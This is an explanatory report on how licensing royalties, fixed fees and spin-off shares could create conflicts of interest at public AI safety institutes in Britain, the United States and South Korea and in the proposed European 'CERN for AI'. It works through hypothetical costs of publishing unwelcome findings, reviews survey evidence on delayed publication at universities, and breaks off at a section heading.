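# Conflicts of interest when public AI safety institutions rely on commercial licensing income

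## What public AI safety bodies do and how they come to earn licensing income

Public AI safety bodies are state-owned or mainly state-funded organisations that research or test the dangers of AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Taxes fund most of these bodies. Some are part of larger research organisations that also earn licensing income, which is money companies pay to use a body's patents, software, models or data. At least one large European proposal would have a new body earn such income from the start.

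Licensing income gives a safety body a stake in the commercial success of the technology it studies. This stake could make the body slower to publish bad news about an AI system, or more willing to sell something dangerous. Nobody has yet measured the effect at an AI safety body. The evidence comes mostly from universities, public-private partnerships and regulators in other fields, and much of it concerns grants, contracts or fees rather than licences.

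### Three existing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is funded through the department's budget. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading AI models before and after release, with companies giving it early access to some of them. It also briefs ministers and gives more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The institute gives away much of its software, including Inspect, an open-source toolkit for testing AI models that anyone may use and alter without paying. The resources it lists include state money, public computing power and access to companies' models, but no licence fees.

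HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute a further £120 million in October. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so their contribution could be worth twice the state's. No licence is involved, and the lab is a borderline case under the definition above because its main job is to apply AI rather than test it.

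The American centre is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre writes guidelines, helps industry draft voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. According to NIST, its work in 2026 includes assessments of two freely downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint exercise with the British institute. NIST says American developers take part voluntarily.

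Congress funds this work modestly. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the centre got up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June, a House committee backed a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. Somebody will eventually suggest that a body with many tasks and an uncertain budget earn part of its income.

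South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory that already earns licensing income. The Korean institute evaluates AI risks, studies policy and works with its foreign counterparts, much as the other two do. The state funds this safety work, but ETRI has collected royalties on telecoms patents since it helped to develop a mobile-phone standard with the American company Qualcomm in the 1990s. ETRI has a patent portfolio, staff who negotiate licences, and long experience of treating research results as assets.

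A reader who asks only who funds the safety team would miss the financial interest of the laboratory that employs the team. This does not mean that the Korean institute itself sells anything.

### Licences, royalties and spin-off shares

A licence is a contract in which the owner of an invention permits somebody else to use it. The company that pays for this right is the licensee. The owner keeps the invention and can usually license it again. A public AI safety body could license a patented method for monitoring AI agents, a suite of tests, a collection of data on attacks, or a trained model. In most research organisations, the staff of a technology transfer office decide what to patent, look for licensees and negotiate terms.

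The two basic forms of payment are a fixed fee and a royalty, which rises with the licensee's sales or use. Suppose an institute develops software that detects when an AI agent is trying to get around its restrictions. It could license the software to a cloud company for a single payment of £500,000, or for 2 per cent of sales, which would bring in £800,000 a year if the company sold £40 million worth of the product annually. If the institute's own testers then discovered that the software misses half of all attempts, publishing the result would reduce the institute's royalties for as long as customers stayed away, but would not affect a fixed fee it had already received.

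A fixed fee makes the interest smaller and easier to see, but some interest remains because the institute may hope for a renewal or a second deal with the same company.

An exclusive licence lets only one company use the invention. Companies pay more for it because it keeps their rivals out, and they often insist on it when they must spend heavily before they can sell anything. The licensor then depends on one company for all its income from that invention, with no other licensees to make up the loss if that company fails or withdraws.

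Research bodies also set up spin-offs, companies founded to sell their inventions, and often take shares in them in place of some or all of the licence fee. The body then gains when the company pays a dividend or when the body sells its shares at a profit. Royalties fall gradually as sales fall, but the value of a share depends on what investors expect of the company's whole future. One bad safety result can therefore remove much of that value in a day, especially if the company is young and has only one product.

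### The laws that made public research bodies earn money

In 1980, the US Congress passed two acts that pushed public laboratories into commercial licensing. Many other countries have copied US laws in this area.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 covers inventions that universities, other non-profit organisations and small firms make with federal money. Before the act, the funding agency usually took the patent, under rules that varied between agencies. The act lets the inventing organisation keep the patent and grant licences, including exclusive ones. In return, the organisation must report the invention, try to get it into use and share royalties with the inventors. A non-profit must spend the remaining royalties on research or education. The government may use the invention free of charge. It also keeps "march-in rights", which let it make the owner license other companies if, for instance,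 the first licensee does nothing with the invention. Congress intended these rights to get unused inventions into use, so they are of little help when an invention should not be used.

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, passed some weeks earlier, made transferring technology to industry part of the mission of the government's own laboratories and required the larger ones to open an office for it. Six years later, the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 amended it to add a financial incentive. Government-run laboratories could now sign joint research agreements with companies and keep their royalties instead of passing them to the Treasury. The inventors get at least 15 per cent of the royalties. But once an agency's royalties exceed 5 per cent of its laboratories' budget for the year, three quarters of the excess goes to the Treasury.

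NIST runs laboratories of this kind, so its AI centre works under these rules. American law gives no domestic copyright in works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so test software written by the centre's own staff would bring in little unless they could patent the method behind it. A British directorate faces a different obstacle, because a ministry generally needs the Treasury's consent to keep what it earns. The British government nevertheless set up an Office for Technology Transfer in 2022 to help public bodies get more value from their inventions. South Korea has had a technology transfer law since 2000. Public bodies in all three countries face pressure to license, but the share of the income that would reach the safety team differs a good deal.

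The first of two arguments for these laws is that they help inventions reach users. Laboratory results usually need development before they become products, and a company will hesitate to spend years on that work if any rival may copy the outcome. Supporters of Bayh-Dole pointed out that the government held some 28,000 patents and that companies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of them. Critics have answered that many of those patents came from defence contractors who could have kept the rights but had seen no market for them, so the figure is weaker evidence against government ownership than it seems.

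The second part is that taxpayers get something back for the research they funded. This is clearer for a government laboratory, where royalties can pay for work that the budget would otherwise cover, than for a university, which keeps the money. The counter-argument is that the public pays twice, first for the research and then for the product, at a price that the patent keeps high.

The case for licensing applies only partly to AI safety. The argument from development costs is strongest for drugs, where trials cost far more than the original discovery. Much of what a safety body makes is software, and Inspect reached its users because the British institute gave it away. The main reason to charge for software of that kind is the income. Licensing a dangerous model or tool can also improve safety, because the owner can choose who gets access and on what conditions, which it cannot do after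 an open release.

### The "CERN for AI" proposal

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has developed that last idea into a full institutional design. It wants Europe to found a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The new body would research how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, build large models and get them into use. That would make it far more commercial than the British or American institute. Because it is still a proposal, it can show how designers would write licensing into such a body's budget, but not how the body would behave afterwards.

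The think tank's 2024 report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, put the cost of the first three years at €31.5 billion, within a range of 30 to 35 billion:

- €13 billion for some 200,000 of Nvidia's AI chips
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €5 billion for the connections between chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €1.5 billion for energy
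- €1 billion for other operations

That comes to €10.5 billion a year, more than a thousand times the American centre's budget for fiscal 2026. Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to find such a sum by reshuffling the existing EU budget, so they looked at common borrowing, which the EU had used during the pandemic, and at pooling money from member states and companies. Borrowing requires a plan for repayment, so they concluded that the institute would have to pay for itself.

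The follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes both core and variable funding. Core funding would come up front from the EU, national governments and some private partners. Variable funding would come from companies that pay for particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property, from licences on models that are not openly released, and from renting out spare computing capacity. The think tank warns that these variable sources are hard to predict and calls for cautious budgeting, but the funding chapter gives no amount for any of them. It is therefore unclear whether the body would need licensing income to survive or would only find it a useful extra, which largely determines how strong the conflict of interest would be.

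Profits could also be shared. Juijn and colleagues suggested a shareholder system, with revenue funding further research or lowering taxpayers' bills. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki wrote of dividends from commercialised models and included both companies and countries among the participants. The think tank favours a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership body that could distribute profits if its governing board agreed.

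The plan for releasing models, which bears most directly on safety, has three stages. At first the body would publish its models openly. Once a model became too risky to publish, for example because of its possible use in cyber attacks or synthetic biology, qualified companies could get its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) in return for funding a programme. For models that raise extreme security concerns, the body would keep the weights, run the model on its own machines and sell access through a dedicated product team. The Centre for Future Generations expects this last stage could bring in more than the programmes cost.

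The body's income would therefore rise with the danger of the model. This makes some sense, because each stage gives the body more control over who uses the model and for what. But a body short of money would have a reason to judge a model too risky to give away, since only then could it charge, and yet not so risky that it shouldn't be sold. None of the three stages is a decision to keep a model off the market altogether.

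The body's governing boards would have to make such a decision. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the full edition of the blueprint, proposes a board of independent experts, outside the director's authority, to advise on releases and audit compliance with a safety framework. A second board, protected from management, would audit the body's strategy and publish parts of its findings. These are serious checks, but a board of the member countries' political representatives would give final approval for major releases, and their votes could depend partly on how much each country has invested. Under a shareholder system, those countries would also collect the dividends.

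The proposals address conflicts of interest, but mostly those of private companies. Juijn and colleagues warned that partner companies might trade trustworthiness for speed, and Petropoulos and colleagues would limit private firms to an advisory role for a related reason. Keeping companies off the board deals with their interest, but not with that of a public body that has to repay a loan from licence fees. The 2024 report would also place a risk assessment unit in the same institution, to analyse dangerous capabilities and pass warnings to governments. If that unit found a serious fault in one of the institution's own licensed models, warning governments would put the institution's licensing income at risk.

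### What an institutional conflict of interest is

An institutional conflict of interest is a risk that an organisation's financial interests, or those of its senior officials, will unduly influence decisions about its main duties. The term comes largely from medicine. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications and noted that no definition is broadly accepted. It used a framework by Elie Akl and colleagues that defines a conflict by the "significant risk" of improper influence that an interest creates. Such interests include patents and other intellectual property that the institution holds, as well as the personal interests of senior officials who act on its behalf.

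Under that framework, an employee has a conflict through the employer only if the employee knows about the employer's interest. The broader definition is more useful for a safety body, because a director can cut a team's budget after a finding that costs the body licensing income, even if nobody on the team had heard of the licence.

An individual conflict of interest affects one person, such as a tester who owns shares in the company whose model is being tested. The usual remedy is to assign the test to a colleague. This does not work for an institutional conflict, because the colleague and the manager who would choose the colleague both work for the institution that has the conflict.

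Either kind of conflict exists even if it never changes a decision, just as a judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict before hearing the case. Bias means that the interest did change decisions. Proving it requires evidence, for instance from comparing the findings of organisations that had the interest with those of similar organisations that did not. Fraud goes further and involves deliberate deception, such as inventing data or lying about a result. Pointing out a conflict is therefore not an accusation, and the conflict remains even if the staff are honest.

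The standard illustration of a conflict of interest is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. As Haarmann and colleagues retell it, the university, the lead scientist James Wilson and the sponsor Biogen had financial ties through a company called Genovo. Genovo funded an institute at the university, the institute financed the trial, and both the company and the university stood to gain if the trial succeeded. These ties would have been a conflict of interest even if Gelsinger had lived, but they don't show whether the money influenced how the researchers ran the trial.

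The medical literature is more useful for its concepts than for its measurements of effects. Of the 48 publications, 45 named bias or distortion of research as a possible consequence, but few of the empirical ones did more than present cases. Gifts, endowments and grants also came up in 45 of the 48. A grant ends on a fixed date while a royalty depends on sales, so findings about one do not apply directly to the other.

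One of the two decisions that matter most for a public AI safety body is whether to publish a negative safety finding, a result showing that a system is dangerous or that a safeguard does not work. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. That same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A tax-funded institute can say this without losing a licence fee, but if it had been collecting royalties on one of those methods, saying so would have lowered the value of its own property.

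The other decision is to restrict a dangerous capability. An institute can withhold it, delay it or limit its use by refusing a licence, attaching conditions to one or stopping the research. For example, an institute might build a tool that finds flaws in software, to test how well AI can attack computer systems, and a security company might offer to buy an exclusive licence. If the institute refuses, it will know exactly how much income it gave up, but it will probably never learn which attacks it prevented.

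## Tracing the income and estimating what an unwelcome finding would cost

A public AI safety body can use its accounts, licence contracts and royalty-sharing rules to estimate how much an unwelcome finding would cost it. Outsiders can usually see only the accounts and have to ask for the rest. The estimate measures temptation but does not predict whether anyone will give in to it, though surveys of university scientists offer some evidence on that.

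### The procedure

1. List every income stream, with the amounts for the last few years and the date on which each contract ends. Accounts often put royalties, fixed fees, dividends and legal settlements into a single line called "other income", so ask for the figures behind it. Include free computing and early access to models. No money changes hands for these, but a body that relies on a company's goodwill for them (access dependence) can still lose them.

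2. Find out whose product each stream depends on, and whether the body tests that product. The dependence may be indirect. If a cloud company pays a royalty on a tool that monitors AI agents, the income also depends on customers continuing to use agents, so a frightening finding about the agents could reduce it too.

3. Follow the money to the people who receive it. A royalty may be split between the inventors, their laboratory, the institution and the national treasury. Ask also what happens to the government grant when licensing income falls. If the ministry makes up the difference, the body has little to lose. If the ministry cut the grant when the royalties began, the body has come to need them.

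4. Measure how much comes from one payer, counting companies with the same owner as one. Work this out both as a share of licensing income and as a share of the whole budget, because a company can dominate the licensing income of a body that hardly needs any.

5. Name everyone who can stop, delay or soften a publication, and check whether they gain from the income. A director may have no royalties but a bonus that depends on licensing targets, or simply a budget to balance. Include managers who have no say over the report but can cut the team's money afterwards.

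The last step is the hardest for outsiders, because few organisations publish their rules for approving reports. It also affects the answer most, since a large royalty matters less if the people who approve publication don't receive it and wouldn't have to replace it if it stopped.

### A worked example

A hypothetical institute tests AI agents and licenses a tool for monitoring them. The government gives it £80 million a year. Its licences bring in £20 million, of which £12 million is a royalty from one cloud company. The inventors take 30 per cent of all licence receipts, so the institute keeps £14 million and has a budget of £94 million.

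The institute's testers discover that the tool misses many of the attacks it is supposed to catch. Suppose that publishing this has a 50 per cent chance of ending the cloud company's licence, and that the institute would need three years to replace the income. Its own share of that licence, after the inventors' 30 per cent, is £8.4 million a year. The expected loss is:

0.5 × £8.4 million × 3 = £12.6 million

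The expected loss is 13 per cent of a year's budget, averaged over the possible outcomes. The institute would actually lose either nothing or £25.2 million, which is 9 per cent of its budget each year for three years.

Most of a research budget goes on salaries, rent and computing contracts that a director can't cut quickly. If those take four fifths of the £94 million, £18.8 million is left. Losing £8.4 million, or nine per cent of the whole budget, would remove 45 per cent of what the director can cut quickly.

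The inventors have more at stake relative to their incomes. Six of them share £3.6 million a year from the cloud company, or £600,000 each. With the same 50 per cent chance of losing three years' payments, each has an expected loss of £900,000, which is many years' pay for most researchers. If one of the six leads the team that tests the tool, the institute has an individual conflict of interest as well as an institutional one.

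The 50 per cent is the weakest number in the calculation, so it is worth trying others:

| Chance that publication ends the licence | Institute's expected loss | Share of a year's budget | Expected loss per inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2.5 million | 3% | £180,000 |
| 50% | £12.6 million | 13% | £900,000 |
| 90% | £22.7 million | 24% | £1.62 million |

The contract can narrow the range, since it may let the licensee leave if the tool proves defective or may commit it to a minimum payment. A licensee with no other supplier is also more likely to ask for a repair than to leave. The three-year period is a guess, and an exclusive licence would probably lengthen it. An institute could reduce all these losses by limiting how much it earns from any one company.

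The loss from a restriction is much less uncertain. If the institute withdraws the tool from sale because it is dangerous, the income stops and the institute loses the full £25.2 million over three years.

### How the form of payment changes the pull

The cloud company in the example pays a royalty, which rewards delay because the institute keeps £700,000 for every month that the licence continues. Staff can delay the finding without suppressing it by asking for another round of checks, some of which may be reasonable. A royalty also gives the institute a small reason to soften a report, because a cautious title and a long list of caveats may save some of the sales.

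With a fixed fee, the timing of the contract matters most. Suppose the company agrees to pay £36 million upfront for three years' use. If the institute publishes an unwelcome finding a week before the signing, the whole sum could be lost, including the institute's own share of £25.2 million. If it publishes a week after the money arrives, it loses nothing until renewal, unless the contract lets the company claim a refund. Someone checking for bias should therefore compare the dates of reports with the dates of negotiations. An institute with many small fixed fees will nearly always be negotiating with somebody, but no single deal will matter much.

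Owning shares in a company gives the institute a financial incentive to avoid bad findings even when the company has no sales. Suppose the institute owns 20 per cent of a spin-off worth £150 million, a stake of £30 million. If a bad finding has a 50 per cent chance of halving the company's value, the institute's expected loss is £7.5 million. If it has no plans to sell, it can ignore this loss for years because the loss exists only on paper. The temptation to delay publication is strongest before a sale or a new round of investment, when the loss becomes real. Selling before publishing would pass the loss to buyers who did not know about the finding, and could also be insider dealing if the shares trade on a stock exchange.

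An institute that holds shares in a spin-off gains from anything that makes the company more valuable, including products the institute did not invent. Its financial interest can therefore extend to technologies outside its own patent portfolio, an effect that a licence often lacks.

### When the answer changes

The expected loss in the worked example falls to zero if the finding is about a product that nobody licenses. If the same institute finds a dangerous flaw in a freely downloadable language model that has no connection with the monitoring tool or the cloud company, it can publish without losing any licensing income. An institute may therefore be trustworthy on most subjects and conflicted on a few, so it makes more sense to judge a particular finding than the institute as a whole.

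The income can also encourage the institute to publish faults it finds in rivals to the tool it licenses, because some of the rivals' customers may then switch. A 10 per cent rise in the cloud company's sales would bring the institute another £840,000 a year. Readers should therefore check whether the institute is harder on its licensee's competitors, as well as whether it leaves out bad news.

Hiding a finding also costs the institute money if it comes out later. Suppose ministers would respond by cutting the institute's grant by a quarter for three years, a loss of £60 million. The licence would also be at the same risk as if the institute had published at once, which adds an expected £12.6 million. The expected cost of exposure would therefore be £72.6 million, compared with £12.6 million for publishing at once. Hiding the finding is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is below 12.6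 ÷ 72.6, or about 17 per cent.

Suppose an inventor who hid the fault would be dismissed if it were exposed, losing £100,000 a year for ten years as well as the £900,000 in expected royalties. Hiding the fault would still pay for the inventor if the chance of exposure were below 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47 per cent. At any chance between 17 and 47 per cent, the institute, with a strong reputation to lose, would do better to publish, but the inventor would do better to keep quiet.

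These sums estimate what the institute and its staff stand to lose from publication. They leave out the harm to customers whom the faulty tool would fail to protect, so they should not be used to decide whether publication is worthwhile.

### ETRI and the Korean AI Safety Institute

ETRI, which hosts South Korea's AI Safety Institute and also develops its own AI models, is the closest real case so far. However, tracing its income shows that most of its patent earnings have little to do with AI.

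ETRI's total budget is hard to state exactly. A trade-fair listing, MWC Barcelona's *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*, gives a research budget of $560 million at the end of 2023, then worth about 730 billion won. ETRI's new president, Park Se-woong, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been running some 600 projects a year at an average of about 1 billion won each, or about 600 billion won in total. *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "발전성 낮은 연구 줄이고, 피지컬 AI '지능'에 집중"* (안, 2026) reports that Park also put ETRI's income from technology fees at around 60 billion won a year. Licensing income therefore equals about 8 to 10 per cent of ETRI's research spending. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years.

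Most of the income comes from standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that any product following a technical standard must use. ip fray's *ETRI announces $34M annual revenue from standard-essential patents* (2026) gives 50.2 billion won for 2025, the highest annual figure so far, and 131.3 billion over three years. Most of it came from communications and immersive media. ETRI has long planned for this income. In 2004 it drew up the first patent strategy of any Korean public institution, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Receives 'Presidential Citation' at Inventors' Day Ceremony*.

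ETRI's media royalties come from phones, televisions, set-top boxes and car systems. ETRI counts more than 5 billion devices that contain its media technology, and its total royalties from these patents have passed 100 billion won. A finding that a chatbot helps people write malicious software would not reduce television sales. An angry manufacturer also could not easily punish ETRI by giving up its licence, because it would still need the patented technology to follow the standard. If it refused to pay, ETRI could sue.

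The financial pull on ETRI is probably small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one electronics company provides a tenth of ETRI's technology fees, or 6 billion won a year, and also develops AI models. Korean research rules generally give inventors at least half of such receipts, so ETRI would keep at most 3 billion won a year. If a critical report on one of the company's models had a 5 per cent chance of stopping payments for three years, ETRI's expected loss would be 0.05 × 3 billion × 3, or 450 million won. That is less than 0.1 per cent of its research budget, compared with 13 per cent in the worked example. ETRI does not break down its published totals by payer, so the real concentration could be higher, but even a company that paid half of the technology fees would raise the expected loss to only about 0.3 per cent of the budget.

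The patents and AI overlap in one case. In January 2026, ETRI sued Meta, which also develops large AI models, over media patents in Germany and at Europe's Unified Patent Court, ip fray reported. If the Korean institute tested one of those models during the dispute, Meta could question its motives whatever the result. A settlement might then make Meta a licensee, and people would instead suspect the institute of favoring Meta.

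#### Whether royalties reach the safety institute

The state pays for the Korean institute's safety work. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) administers, covers the institute and allows the government to fund it. According to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, Korea plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust next year, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. ETRI's standard-essential patents earned more in 2025 than the ministry plans to spend on all AI safety and trust work.

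It is unclear whether any of the patent money reaches the safety team. ETRI says it reinvests media royalties in fundamental research but does not list the projects. When the safety institute opened in November 2024, Asia Business Daily reported that eight people had come on secondment from ETRI, with plans for 18 by January and eventually about 30. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) put the number of technical evaluators at only six. If ETRI pays part of the staff salaries, or provides offices and computers from general funds, some royalties may also be supporting the safety work indirectly, without anyone having planned it. ETRI's rules for distributing royalties and the safety institute's payroll would settle the question.

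A seconded evaluator who expects to return to an ETRI laboratory also has an interest in staying on good terms with it, even if the safety institute receives no royalties.

ETRI lists the AI Safety Institute among its departments, alongside two AI laboratories and the Technology Commercialization Division. ETRI's president wants the organisation to earn more from licences. Neither fact establishes who approves the safety institute's reports, so a reader should ask whether its director can publish without the consent of ETRI's president or the ministry.

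#### ETRI as a developer of AI

ETRI's own AI work creates a more direct interest than its patents do. In August 2025, it began work on a large model in a consortium led by the Korean company NC AI. The consortium was one of five teams that the science ministry had chosen to build national foundation models. By December, ETRI was training a model with 100 billion parameters. It also publishes its own smaller models, including Eagle, a Korean language model that anyone can download.

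A bad test result for Eagle would cost ETRI no licence fees, because it gives the model away. It could still embarrass the laboratory that made it and weaken the case for its next government project. ETRI would have this interest as a developer even if it had never sold a patent. The safety institute also has a stated aim of helping the industry. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised at the opening that it would be a collaborative institution rather than a regulator and would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles abroad, Asia Business Daily reported. An unwelcome finding about a Korean model would conflict with that promise more directly than it would threaten any royalty.

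#### How the Korean case may change

Under Korea's Project-Based System, researchers at state institutes had to compete for contracts that paid for their research and part of their salaries. Park said that critics compared ETRI's researchers to salespeople trying to earn a living. The government is abolishing the system. It will pay researchers' salaries in full and limit new contract work (이, 2026, *PBS 폐지 안착 속도…출연연 인건비 전액 지원·신규수탁 제한*). ETRI wants to raise the share of its research that serves state-set missions from 22 per cent to 90 per cent by 2030 (헤럴드경제, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장, ‘임무형 R&D’ 90% 전환*). Researchers with secure salaries have less to fear from offending a project's funder.

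At the same time, Park wants technology fees to exceed 100 billion won a year. Fees of 100 billion won would be 14 per cent of a 730 billion won budget. Park plans to file two or three times as many high-quality foreign patents and produce more results that companies can commercialise, and expects the effect to take about three years. 헤럴드경제 also reported plans to invest more in research that leads directly to start-ups.

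ETRI is concentrating its research on AI while it pursues this target. If much of the extra 40 billion won comes from AI licences and shares in AI start-ups, the safety institute could end up testing products that its host profits from. ETRI also names AI safety and testing among its research priorities. If it patents a testing method that later becomes part of an international standard, even a finding about how well the tests work could affect its royalties. None of this has happened yet, but it could, so the favourable result for 2026 will need checking again in a few years.

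### The state as shareholder

A safety body with no licences or shares of its own may still belong to a government that has them. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, for example, has about £500 million to spend and takes stakes in British AI companies. The government set up the fund in 2025 in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also runs the AI Security Institute. One secretary of state therefore became responsible both for the value of the shares and for the body whose findings might reduce it.

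Suppose the fund owns 5 per cent of a company worth £400 million, and the institute publishes a finding that halves the company's value. The state loses £10 million on paper, but the institute's budget stays the same and its staff lose nothing. The connection appears only in the last step of the five-step procedure, which covers the people who can influence publication. A minister who announced the investment may dislike seeing another part of the same department discredit it, and ministers also negotiate the institute's next budget. The pressure is therefore as much political as financial, and an estimate in pounds will understate it.

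The institute has early access to some models, so it may also know of a weakness months before investors do. That knowledge would help a fund decide whether to buy shares in the model's developer or one of its rivals. If companies suspected that test results were reaching the fund, they could withdraw access, and the institute needs that access more than any fee.

The United States has a looser version of the same arrangement. In August 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and its AI centre, agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Intel sells processors rather than leading AI models, so few of the centre's evaluations are likely to affect Intel's share price.

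Moving the shares to another ministry would put different ministers in charge of the shares and the safety body. The state would still have a financial interest, because the gains would go to the same public budget that funds the safety body. The practical risk depends on whether the people responsible for the shares can see, delay or change the safety body's findings before publication.

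## Judging the risk to publication: evidence from universities that license inventions

In 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of more than 2,000 American life scientists. About 20 per cent had delayed publishing their own results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Krimsky (2018) puts their number at 410 and reports that 28 per cent of them, about 115 people or one in eighteen respondents, did so because the results were undesired.

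American universities are a reasonable comparison for a safety body that licenses its work, because they too earn royalties and hold shares in spin-offs. The surveys' general weakness is that they ask individual scientists about their own papers, so they miss cases where a dean or director quietly discourages a project without the scientist noticing.

### How often scientists delay unwelcome results

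Blumenthal's team mailed its questionnaire to staff at the 50 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Nearly two thirds replied. Scientists could give more than one reason for delaying publication, and the most common was to leave time for a patent application. Other reasons were to protect a lead over rival laboratories and to settle a dispute about who owned the invention.

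"Undesired" is a vague word. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014), Blumenthal's team meant it to cover both self-censorship and delays imposed by a sponsor. It could also cover a scientist who held back an experiment because it contradicted his own theory, with no money involved. The question was also about delay, so respondents may not have thought to count results they had abandoned.

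The team also compared scientists who were commercialising their work, for example through patents, licences or a new company, with those who were not. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a long delay were about three times as high in the commercial group. Industry funding on its own raised the odds by only about a third. This comparison is the survey's closest evidence on licensing income, and it suggests that having a stake in an invention matters more than taking a company's grant. However, it covers long delays for any reason. In most countries an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent, so some of these delays were ordinary legal caution, unrelated to whether the results were unfavourable.

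Members of the same team ran a follow-up survey in late 2006 and early 2007, again at the 50 universities with the most NIH money. *Heller's Darren Zinner*, published by Brandeis University, reports that almost 2,100 of some 2,900 eligible scientists replied, and that 20 per cent had industry funding. Kneller and colleagues report that 5 per cent of the scientists with industry funding had seen a publication delayed by more than six months to hold back undesired results, compared with 1 per cent of the rest.

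Together these figures imply an overall rate of a little under 2 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent a decade earlier. If the two sets of questions were comparable, the practice had become about two thirds less common. Universities had tightened their rules in the meantime, but scientists may also have become warier of admitting to the practice. The fivefold gap between the two groups is based on very few people, roughly 20 in each, so it could easily have been threefold or eightfold.

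Some much larger percentages in this literature measure how often scientists withhold data, materials or information from each other. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47 per cent of geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind a published finding had been refused at least once in three years. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* covers a related survey of 2,893 life scientists, in which 44 per cent of geneticists had withheld something, which included keeping quiet about unpublished work in casual conversation. Withholding was more common among scientists who consulted for companies or owned shares in them, which fits the 1997 result. But refusing to share materials with a competitor is different from suppressing a safety finding, so these figures shouldn't be used as estimates of suppression.

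#### Surveys that come closer to licences

John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed 414 biomedical researchers in 2004, about a fifth of them in government laboratories or non-profit institutes. They reported in *Where Excludability Matters* (2007) that 18 per cent of the researchers had some licensing income, and about 5 per cent had received more than $50,000 in total.

Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, also report that 7 per cent of the researchers had delayed publication by more than a month in the previous two years to protect the commercial value of a discovery. In answer to another question, 4 per cent said they had decided at least once not to publish a result for that reason. This is the best available figure for results withheld entirely rather than delayed. But it represents about 17 people, and it does not distinguish a scientist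 who kept a useful manufacturing method secret from one who buried a failed test of his own invention.

Licence contracts often restrict publication temporarily. A survey of 112 companies that license university inventions found delay clauses in 90 per cent of the university contracts. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole cite this figure in *Delay and secrecy*, and their own survey is useful because it covers Germany's large public research institutes as well as its universities. Among researchers whose outside money came from industry, 41 per cent reported a partial or complete ban on publishing some of their work, compared with 7 per cent of those with other outside sponsors. Each 10 per cent increase in industry's share of a researcher's outside budget was associated with a 4.4 percentage point rise in the chance of a delay or ban. This relationship held after they adjusted for the possibility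 that less open researchers seek out industry money.

The German figures are much higher than the American ones because they include every contractual restriction, most of which probably protected trade secrets. They concern sponsorship, where the company writes the publication clause into a research contract. A licensee usually pays for an existing invention and has less say than a sponsor over what the laboratory does next.

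Industry sponsors do not often ask researchers to withhold or delay results. Patricia Tereskerz and colleagues surveyed about 230 academics who ran industry-funded medical trials, and sponsors had asked nine (4 per cent) to withhold results and 30 (13 per cent) to delay them, according to Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care*. UVA Health's *Study offers key insights about how industry funding compromises integrity* adds that the researchers who relied most heavily on industry were the most likely to report questionable pressure. This supports measuring how concentrated an institution's income is, although the survey counted requests and does not show how many researchers agreed to them.

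This literature is mostly about sponsorship, partly because sponsorship is more common than licensing and brings in more money. Kneller and colleagues interviewed 90 companies about an important dealing with a university, and only two described one that was mainly a licence. In 2012, American universities received $4.1 billion from industry for research and $2.6 billion from licensing.

### Studies that found little harm

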